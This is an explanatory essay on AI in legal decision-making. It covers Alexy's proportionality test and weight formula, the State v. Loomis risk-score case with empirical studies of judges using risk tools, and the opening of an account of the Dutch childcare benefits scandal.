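# Human judgement and AI in legal decisions: proportionality, dignity and reconstructable reasoning

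## What a legal decision requires and where AI enters it

Judges and public officials decide what the law means for particular people: whether a defendant goes to prison, whether a family keeps a benefit, whether a foreign national may stay in the country. Courts and agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in some of this work to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, compare a draft judgment with earlier ones and condense long files. Some judges also use language models (AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents) to help write the reasons for a decision. Lawyers disagree about how far such help can go when a decision requires weighing one person's interests against everyone else's. Much of that disagreement predates the software, because it concerns what such weighing involves and whether anyone can check it.

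### From the facts to the appeal

An invented case shows the stages of a decision. A forty-year-old man has lived in a country since he was nine. He never became a citizen, but his wife and two children are citizens. A court convicted him of armed robbery, and he has served his sentence. Under the immigration statute, the authority "may" expel a foreign national who endangers public safety.

The official handling the case starts with the facts. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG)* explains that German authorities must investigate these on their own initiative. In an English or American trial, the parties present the evidence and the judge or jury decides what to believe. The man's conviction and marriage are on record, but the official can only predict whether he will rob again.

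The official then applies a rule by placing the case under a general norm, which lawyers call subsumption. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gives an example from German criminal law. The statute punishes murder with life imprisonment. Killing treacherously is murder. Knowingly exploiting a victim's unsuspecting and defenceless state is treacherous, and killing a sleeping person who has taken no special precautions is exploitation of that kind. The defendant killed such a person, so the sentence is life imprisonment. The conclusion follows logically from the premises, but logic does not establish the premises, which a defence lawyer would challenge. Alexy therefore distinguishes internal justification, the derivation of the result from the premises, from external justification, the argument for the premises themselves.

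Subsumption settles only part of the expulsion case. Even if the man endangers public safety, the statute provides only that the official "may" expel him, so the official can lawfully expel him or let him stay. Discretion is this freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes. The official must still use the power for the purpose the legislature intended, consider the relevant facts and respect constitutional rights.

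The official then writes the decision down. Under the duty to give reasons, the official must state grounds that the parties and a higher court can check. The man learns from these grounds what to attack on appeal. A reviewing court usually asks whether the facts hold up, whether the official read the statute correctly and whether the choice stayed within its legal limits, rather than whether it would have expelled him itself. How closely courts look varies considerably between countries. Where the official had discretion, the stated grounds may be almost all the court has to work with.

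All of this concerns one man and his family, which is why dignity comes up so often in debates about AI in the law. Dignity is the worth each person has as an individual, and because of it no one may be treated merely as an item in a category.

### The proportionality test

Expulsion would interfere with the man's right to family life. Many constitutions and human rights treaties allow such an interference only if it is proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. Courts usually assess proportionality in four steps. *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (Alexy, 2014) includes only the last three.

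1. **Legitimate aim.** The state must be pursuing something it may properly pursue. Preventing robberies qualifies. Getting rid of an unpopular minority does not.
2. **Suitability.** The measure must do at least something for the aim. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a rule that made falconers pass a shooting examination before they could get a falconry licence, since the examination did nothing to promote proper falconry. Few measures fail at this point, Alexy notes, because almost any measure helps its aim a little.
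3. **Necessity.** No equally effective measure may be available that interferes less. The same court overturned a ban on Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice. The ban was there to stop shoppers from mistaking them for chocolate, and a label would have done that just as well.
4. **Balancing.** The harm to the right must not outweigh the benefit of the measure.

Suitability and necessity are largely questions of cause and effect. Evidence can help to show, for example, whether supervision and a reporting duty would keep the public as safe from this man as expelling him would. By the time an official gets to balancing, every remaining option means that somebody loses something.

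Alexy's rule for this last step, the "Law of Balancing", is that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The rule is sometimes easy to apply. For example, a duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets interferes only lightly with the tobacco trade, while the health risks of smoking are grave. The Constitutional Court called the outcome obvious.

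A dispute over the satirical magazine *Titanic* was harder. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 German marks. The Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with free expression, because it might deter the staff from working as they had. It then assessed each insult separately. "Born Murderer" belonged to a running joke about birth names, in which the Federal President appeared as a "born Citizen", so the harm to the officer was moderate at most and damages for it were disproportionate. "Cripple" was humiliating and did him serious harm, so the award could stand for that insult. Although the parties and the award were the same, the court reached different results on the two insults because it graded the harm differently, and it gave reasons for each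 grade.

### The weight formula

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had written that there are "no rational standards" for weighing of this kind, so that judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Alexy answered with a formula meant to show that balancing has a structure, much as subsumption has:

W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The terms with a 1 belong to the right, and those with a 2 to the aim that competes with it.

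- **W**, the result, is the concrete weight of the right in this particular case.
- **I₁** is how severely the measure interferes with the right. **I₂** is how severely the competing aim would suffer if the state held back.
- **W₁** and **W₂** are abstract weights, the importance of the right and of the aim apart from any case. Life, for instance, ranks above the general freedom to do as one likes. Often the two are equal and cancel out.
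- **R₁** and **R₂** are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.

In Alexy's scheme, interference and abstract weight take the values 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability takes the value 1 if the assumption is certain or reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the measure stands if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the state may adopt the measure or drop it, so balancing itself leaves room for discretion.

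Alexy doubles the values from 1 to 2 to 4 because he holds that a right resists interference more and more strongly as the interference deepens. He illustrates this with a finer scale of nine grades and an absurd case, a life sentence for throwing a cigar stub into the street. With doubling, the offender's liberty gets a weight of 256. Numbering the grades 1 to 9 and subtracting would give it a weight of 8.

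Two officials now consider the expulsion case. Both regard family life and public safety as equally important in the abstract and treat the effect on the family as certain.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to family life (I₁) | 4 | 2 |
| Danger to the public if he stays (I₂) | 2 | 4 |
| Reliability of the claim about the family (R₁) | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability of the claim about the danger (R₂) | 1/2 | 1 |
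| Calculation | 4 / (2 × 1/2) | 2 / 4 |
| Result | 4 | 0.5 |
| Outcome | The right prevails and he stays | The expulsion stands |

Official A looks at thirty-one years of residence and two children at school, and regards the prediction of another robbery as no more than plausible. Official B thinks the family could keep in touch across a border, gives great weight to the fact that the robbery was armed, and regards the risk as well established. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, because the officials have to supply the grades that the formula records. Alexy accepts this, and writes in the later article that the numbers stand for propositions such as "the interference with the freedom of expression is serious", which only argument can justify.

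The formula does show where the officials disagree and how much each grade affects the result. If Official B's grades for harm and danger stay the same but the reliability of the forecast falls from 1 to 1/2, the result rises from 0.5 to 1, a stalemate. If the reliability falls to 1/4, the result is 2 and the man stays. The reliability of the prediction about him may therefore decide the case, even if nobody changes their mind about the value of family life or the gravity of robbery.

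The formula can also be used to infer a grade that a court did not state. When the Constitutional Court upheld the criminal prohibition of cannabis, it called the legislature's factual assumptions about the drug's dangers only "maintainable", a reliability of 1/2, but it did not explicitly grade the interference with liberty. Alexy infers that grade by giving the danger to public health the highest grade, 4, and halving it for uncertainty, which makes the denominator 2. If the prohibition was constitutional, the result cannot exceed 1, so the court must have graded the interference with liberty at most 2, or moderate. A reader who thinks that criminal punishment for using a drug is a serious interference can then see which premise to dispute.

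### Whether the two sides have a common measure

A well-known objection to balancing is that the competing interests are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to asking whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy. If there is no answer to how many months of a father's absence equal one robbery prevented, for example, the formula only puts numbers on a preference.

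Alexy replies that judges compare how much each thing matters from the point of view of the constitution, rather than the things themselves. He argues that this shared point of view and a rough scale, such as light, moderate and serious, are enough to make the two sides comparable. People will disagree about what the constitution values, but they will be arguing about the same subject. In his view, anyone who rejects this has to make the stronger claim that rational argument about constitutional values is impossible. Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges* (2013), adds that Scalia's image is misleading because nothing converts length into weight, whereas apples and oranges can be weighed on the same scale or priced by the pound. In his view, constitutional rights and public goods are more like fruit.

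A narrower objection concerns the arithmetic. In *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, Niels Petersen (2013) argues that grades such as light and serious can be ranked, but the ranking does not establish that serious is exactly four times light. If such grades are multiplied and divided, the arbitrary choice of numbers can determine the result. Borowski responds to Petersen that the numbers only illustrate a judgement, and that a scale with three coarse steps is almost as easy to justify as a plain ranking.

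The expulsion case suggests that each of them is right about part of the field. Any rising scale gives the same winner for Officials A and B, but the stalemate depends on the numbers chosen. It arose from a moderate harm (2) set against a serious danger (4) of reliability 1/2. If the grades are numbered 1, 2 and 3 instead, the result is about 1.3 and the man stays. If they are numbered 1, 2 and 5, it is 0.8 and he goes. When severity and uncertainty favour opposite outcomes, the formula's answer depends on the scale, so anyone who builds it into software has to choose a scale.

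Borowski holds that balancing can rationally establish a single outcome in some cases but not in others, and he thinks most people in the field agree. *From Constitutional Discretion to the Positivist Weight Formula* proposes a replacement for Alexy's equation, arguing that the original does not express how the laws of balancing narrow a decision-maker's choices. For an official deciding an expulsion case, the two equations have much the same practical effect. The structure helps expose bad arguments, but in a hard case two careful people can still grade the competing considerations differently and both stay within the law.

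### Score, comparison, summary and draft

Decision support is AI output given to a person who formally takes the decision. There are four main kinds, and each affects a different part of the expulsion case.

A score is a number or category that expresses a prediction, for example a high risk of reoffending. It bears on the danger to the public (I₂) and on how reliable that assessment is (R₂), but not on how much the children would lose. A score also does not come with a reliability grade in Alexy's sense. Someone has to decide whether a prediction derived from other offenders is certain, plausible or merely not evidently false when applied to this man. As the arithmetic above shows, that decision can reverse the outcome.

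A comparison shows what other decision-makers did in earlier cases that are set beside the current one. Its appeal is consistency, meaning that different people at different times decide like cases alike. Official A and Official B would each learn whether colleagues usually grade such a family's loss as moderate or serious, but not whether those colleagues were right or whether this family resembles the others in the ways that matter.

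A summary condenses the file, so it affects the finding of facts, on which every later step depends. If a summary of 600 pages leaves out the letter from the daughter's school, the official may grade the harm to family life without knowing about the letter, and no one reading the written grounds will see that anything is missing.

An AI draft is proposed text for the decision itself, and it can include the grades used in balancing. If a draft states that "the interference with family life is moderate", it gives the official a conclusion, with fluent reasons, on a question that discretion and balancing leave to human judgement. The official may not have formed a view before reading it.

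Figures on actual use are patchy. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 United States federal judges and received 112 replies in December 2025. Of the 110 who answered the question about tasks, 30% used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, while 4.5% said it informed their decisions and 1.8% (two judges) said they used it to make decisions. The numbers are small, fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges replied, and judges may be reluctant to admit to the more sensitive uses. The answers are also not entirely consistent, since fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had reported earlier in the survey that they used particular AI tools at least rarely.

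Other reports describe more use of AI for drafting. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (March 2026) described federal judges trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. A National Center for State Courts study, covered in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, found some judges using it to summarise lengthy filings or draft written work, though the study deliberately sampled early adopters. This evidence suggests that American judges use AI mostly for tasks surrounding a decision and, as far as they report, seldom for the weighing itself.

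### Full automation

Decision support leaves a person in charge, at least formally, whereas under full automation a system issues the decision and nobody considers the individual case. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in LexMea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automatic administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, which is latitude in judging whether an open-ended legal condition applies. For example, regional broadcasters may automatically issue notices demanding the German broadcasting fee under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, again provided there is no discretion or margin of appreciation. The expulsion of the convicted man could not be fully automated, because the statute says "may" and so leaves discretion.

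Even a decision without discretion can be wrong for someone if the system does not collect information about their circumstances. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a German state parliament, therefore combined the same rule with a duty for authorities that use automatic systems. They must take account of facts a person reports if those facts matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would not pick them up.

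Austria is moving away from a stricter rule. The Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a ministerial draft of March 2026, state that existing law requires a human to approve every administrative decision. The draft would permit fully automated written decisions, on the ground that they make procedures considerably more economical. The Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026) shows that the proposal had become a government bill by the end of May.

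Rules of this kind govern decisions made without a person, and do much less about an official who signs whatever the system proposes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a heavy caseload with tight deadlines can encourage it. The usual safeguard is human oversight, which means a person's real ability to understand, question and depart from an AI output, but a signature does not prove that the person had that ability or used it.

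### What it means to reconstruct a decision

Courts and legislators often ask that AI-assisted reasoning be traceable or reconstructable, which means that others must be able to retrace it afterwards. This demand can be understood in two ways, and a decision may satisfy only one of them.

On the narrower reading, reconstructable reasoning requires that others be able to check the stated grounds. The decision sets out its facts, its rule and its grades, and a reader can test whether the premises are sound and the result follows. Alexy reconstructed the cannabis judgment in this way, working from the published text without access to the judges' deliberations. Legal systems have traditionally required no more than this. Nobody records a judge's private thoughts or which paragraphs a law clerk wrote, and a judgment with good reasons survives on appeal. A defender of AI drafting can argue that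 the same standard should apply to a language model's draft.

The more demanding reading requires a record of which tool the official used, what the official put into it, what it produced and what the official changed. Suppose a language model wrote Official B's expulsion order and B signed it after two minutes. The order's grounds might pass every test on appeal, and only a record would show that nobody had weighed the family's loss against the danger. The defender's comparison with law clerks is weaker here than it first appears, because a judge can question a clerk about a draft and the clerk can explain which documents she read. A language model will also answer such a question, but its answer is new text that may not match how it produced the draft.

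Software can make such records easy to keep. According to the Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes, when a chatbot guides applicants through a procedure, the stored exchange makes the guidance more traceable than an official's, because an official need only make a brief note where necessary. This passage covers only advice to applicants, not the weighing of their interests. The European Union's AI Act applies the idea more widely. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act treats the administration of justice as a high-risk field, and that it requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep logs for a specified period and ensure that the staff overseeing those systems have the necessary competence, training and authority.

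A log of this kind covers only the system an organisation has officially adopted, so it would not record a clerk's use of a public chatbot. When Jaitley and colleagues asked federal judges what others in their chambers used AI for, one replied, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." About one judge in four had no official policy on AI use. In chambers like these, readers may be able to check the published reasons even though the judge who signed them could not say how they were written.

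## Risk scores in criminal sentencing: State v. Loomis

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known court case on risk scores. Loomis's score was in his file, the prosecutor argued from it, and the trial judge mentioned it aloud when he passed sentence. But the company that made the software kept its formula secret, so nobody else could say how it had weighed the facts about Loomis. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set rules for using such scores. The justices assumed that a judge who sees a score still decides about the individual, and researchers have since gathered evidence on whether that is true.

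### The charge and the sentence

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the other three charges were dismissed but "read in", so the judge could still consider them when sentencing him, up to the maximum of seventeen and a half years for the two offences he admitted.

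The judge ordered a background report, which included an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. Loomis was rated high risk on all three of its scales, which cover misconduct before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which together suggested to him that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed two consecutive sentences totalling six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

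### From a group to one person

COMPAS draws on the offender's criminal file and an interview. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers, which recorded twelve arrests, four new charges or arrests on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The software converts such information into a score from one to ten on each scale. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, that outside attempts to reconstruct the secret formula suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum.

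The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a better-documented tool whose scores judges in dozens of American jurisdictions see before deciding on bail, shows how such a sum works. It uses the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history. Its designers measured how strongly each of these nine facts was associated with later problems, such as missed court dates and new crime, among past defendants, and converted the results into whole-number points. For a new defendant, the software adds up the points and places the total on a scale, which runs from one to six for missed court dates and for new crime.

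Suppose police rearrested 40 of every 100 past defendants with a particular total score. The 40% describes that group. It does not show whether a new defendant resembles the 40 or the other 60, and someone still has to decide whether 40% counts as "high". Northpointe acknowledges in its own guide, which the Wisconsin justices quoted, that risk assessment is "not about prediction at the individual level". The state's Department of Corrections gave the example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

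### Loomis's three arguments

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of the score had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis first argued that using the score violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not verify it without knowing how COMPAS weighed the answers. The court replied that he could check the answers, had seen the same scores as the judge and could offer evidence against them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the court never addressed his inability to examine how much each answer counted. This objection is slightly unfair, since the justices acknowledged the secrecy and required a warning about it. However, a warning is little use to a defendant who wants to show that the formula counts his arrests too heavily.

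The research on COMPAS was also mixed. A New York study had found its recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 study for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Her colleagues had still refused a brief from Northpointe, which she called a mistake.

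Race was part of the dispute about accuracy. The news organisation ProPublica had analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise later work on why such disputes are hard to settle. If two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot have both equal error rates across the groups and high scores that indicate the same likelihood of rearrest in each.

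Loomis's second argument was that a score derived from group data denied him an individualised sentence. The court agreed that this would raise a due process problem if the score were the determinative factor. But the justices reasoned that a score considered alongside other factors gives the judge more information for reaching an individualised sentence. They expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the defendant, and cited official guidance that corrections staff could be expected to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

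Loomis's third argument was about gender, which COMPAS took into account, though the parties disagreed about how. The court held that including gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether using gender in the scores violated equal protection.

### What the court allowed and forbade

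Under the judgment, a score may be one relevant factor when a judge:

- considers an alternative for a low-risk offender who would otherwise go to prison;
- assesses whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective;
- sets the terms of probation or supervision.

A judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes a score must carry a written warning about the tool's secret weights, its reliance on group data, the questions about racial disparity, the lack of a Wisconsin validation study and the fact that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

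It is hard to see how a judge could keep the permitted and forbidden uses apart. If the choice is between probation and prison, a judge who finds that community supervision would be unsafe will send the offender to prison. Loomis's judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. He later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer had made that conclusion easier to reach by conceding that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The judge may well have been right about what he would have done, but he was defending his own decision, and nobody could check by repeating the hearing without the score.

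Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell from a transcript which of the two a judge had done. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular sentence, so that an appeal court had something to review.

### Judges with and without a score

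Researchers, unlike the appeal court, can give judges a score in some cases and withhold it in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a randomised trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. This choice matched the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and in 75.5% when the judge had. The share of defendants who had to post cash hardly changed (25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it).

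The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy in identifying who would miss court or offend again. Following the tool in every case would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have done neither. These results came from interim data. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, had earlier found hints in the same trial that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for men with high scores. The later analysis found no significant change in accuracy for either sex.

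A larger trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files without hearing from anyone. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first-arrest cases. The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool, whereas in Wisconsin the tool was harsher than the judge. In the group without the score, judges set cash bail in 52.7% of cases although the PSA recommended release, compared with 46.1% in the group with it. The published counts imply that agreement with the recommendation rose from about 42% to 48%. As in Wisconsin, the rise was about six percentage points and disagreement remained common.

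Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing is a closer comparison with Loomis than bail, which is a narrower decision. In the early 2000s the state built risk scores into its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nonviolent offenders just below and just above the score at which the guidelines stopped recommending an alternative to jail or prison, so the two groups had almost the same measured risk. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

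Virginia wanted scores to have this effect and Wisconsin prohibits it, but the result still makes it harder to trust that a Wisconsin judge can see a score and not let it influence the decision about prison. The result does not show that judges simply followed the scores, since Virginia's judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended diversion.

### Deference and selective disregard

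Most of these judges therefore did not show automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no good evidence of over-reliance in courts and call the effects of scores on bail and sentencing "at most modest". In Virginia, judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Experiments outside court had similar results. In one by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, described in the review, participants predicted reoffending, then saw an algorithm's advice and changed their predictions in 7% of cases. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than a control group but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. Participants in both experiments faced nothing like a judge's caseload or career risks, so the results are better evidence of how people treat advice in general than of how courts treat it.

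Judges can also defer strongly to recommendations in close cases even when the average effect is small. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who then reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A judge might therefore understand a score perfectly well and still follow it for protection.

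The opposite problem is selective disregard, where a judge follows the score for some defendants but not others. Virginia's judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that scores changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores.

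The judges were also lenient towards young defendants, who tend to score high because age counts heavily in the formula. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Researchers cannot distinguish leniency that looks like bias, as towards white defendants, from leniency that may be mercy, as towards the young, by counting overrides.

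### The case for scores

Supporters of risk scores compare them with unaided judges, whose decisions may be less individualised than the Wisconsin justices supposed. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes evidence that judges and other experts may act much like simple, interpretable algorithms. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, for example, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants. A published formula would at least let defendants see which factors are used.

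Statistical models can also predict better than judges. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose results Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, compared bail judges with a machine-learning model. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to underestimate the risk of high-risk defendants facing minor charges and overestimate the risk of low-risk defendants facing serious ones. In a simulation, using the model could have reduced crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without increasing detention, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

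Those gains came from a purpose-built model in a simulation, and most courts use simpler tools. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a person who later gets into trouble than to one who does not. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect tool would achieve 1. Studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

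The best evidence that scores can beat practising judges comes from a large mid-Atlantic city. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges, who overrode the tool's recommendation 18% of the time. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released more people. They compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look inaccurate just for being strict.

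For 90% of the judges, overriding the tool led to more missed court dates and new arrests than following it would have. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

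In Dane County, though, the tool alone did worse than the judge. Whether a tool does better than a judge seems to depend on the tool, the judge and the local population, so each court has reason to test a tool on its own cases before relying on general claims about its accuracy.

### Keeping a judge in the loop

Courts and legislators often respond to concerns about AI by keeping a "human in the loop", who sees the output and makes the final decision. Some legal scholars argue that this may be no safer than letting the software decide alone. A judge cannot correct a weighting that the developer keeps secret. If most judges predict worse when they override a score, their involvement also adds errors. It also becomes less clear who is responsible, because the developer can say that the judge decided and the judge can point to the tool. European Union law partly addresses this because a score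 can itself count as the decision under that law. A more radical answer is to limit software to defined tasks that need no legal judgement and have judges do the rest without it.

The trials support only part of this criticism. The judges in Wisconsin and Utah did not just approve whatever the tool recommended, and in Wisconsin the judge spared some people unnecessary cash bail. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also gives reasons to let judges override the algorithm, including errors in the data, unusual facts and morally relevant information that the algorithm never received. Full delegation would remove the judge, who is best placed to notice these.

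Those who want to keep the judge involved have suggested ways to make that involvement more effective. One is to improve how the tool displays its results. The PSA printout lists the tool's nine inputs and the events in the criminal record behind them, so a judge can notice a conviction that belongs to somebody else. Training might also help. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the tool leaves out, such as a defendant's finances when they set bail.

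Another option is to extend Abrahamson's proposal by requiring judges to give reasons whenever they follow or depart from a score. An appeal court could check those reasons in each case, and researchers could look for patterns across many cases, such as more leniency for white defendants. But judges might learn to paste in a standard paragraph. None of the studies above compared judges who had to give such reasons with judges who did not, so the benefit is plausible but untested.

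### Prediction and the deserved sentence

Most of these comparisons measure the quality of a decision by how well it predicts behaviour. That makes sense for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. They point out that sentencing is different, since a judge may pursue several aims. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation (removing an offender from society). Retribution depends on what the offender did and how much he was to blame, so the judge could not have worked out how many years Loomis deserved for fleeing a traffic officer from even a perfect forecast of his future behaviour.

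These aims can conflict when the defendant is young. Young people reoffend more, so their scores are higher, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they regard the young as less culpable. A nineteen-year-old may therefore be a greater risk than a forty-year-old but deserve less punishment for the same burglary. In the final version of the Virginia study (2024), Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. A more accurate score would not settle whether that is an improvement, which depends on how much weight one gives to culpability.

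Even a judge who cares only about preventing crime needs more than a risk score. As Imai and colleagues explain, the score estimates what a person will do without an intervention, but not how the intervention would change that. Among three defendants with the same high score, cash bail might stop one from offending, make no difference to another and make the third more likely to offend.

Developers also have to choose what to predict. Many tools are tested against rearrest or reconviction, which miss unreported crimes and depend partly on how heavily an area is policed. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the decision to predict at all, the choice of outcome and the measure of accuracy are all normative. A tool that predicts any new arrest can count a minor offence and a violent one alike, so a judge who sees only "high risk" may not know which to expect.

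## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: decisions without proportionality

Dutch officials who reclaimed childcare benefit in the 2010s believed that the law gave them no discretion, whereas the judge who sentenced Loomis could weigh the risk score against everything else he knew. If a parent could not prove that she had paid all of a year's childcare costs, the officials took back the whole year's benefit, and for eight years the country's highest administrative court upheld this practice. The tax authority also used software to choose which parents to check, so the affair became a standard warning about government algorithms. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that thousands of parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The cabinet resigned a month later, and the state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims and offered them at least €30,000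 each.

### How a small gap cost a year's benefit

Working parents in the Netherlands can get back part of their childcare costs, depending on their income, and must pay the rest themselves. In 2019 the state paid more than €3 billion to 656,000 parents, according to *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), in which the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for these disputes, examined its own record. The average family had costs of €6,500, received €4,700 and had to pay the remaining €1,800.

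The tax authority paid the benefit in advance with little checking and examined later whether parents were entitled to it. It began checking systematically only after 2009. Some parents therefore received demands to repay several years of benefits at once, totalling tens of thousands of euros that they had already spent.

An internal memo of the tax authority, *Adviesnota Hoger Beroep*, describes a mother of four whose childcare had cost €7,446.85 by June 2014. She could prove that she had paid €6,204. The authority stopped her benefit because of the missing €1,242.85. A district court ruled on her case in November 2015, and the memo recommended an appeal. Another parent had to repay thousands of euros because she could not account for €190. Nextens reported a case in which the authority denied benefit for the whole of 2013 because of a difference of €115.

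### What the model did and what people did

From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model to help decide which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Officials then examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. The inputs included income and, until October 2018, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and reported that officials did not learn why an application had scored highly. They therefore had a reason to suspect a parent but no indication of what to look for, whereas American bail judges can read the nine inputs on the printout of the Public Safety Assessment.

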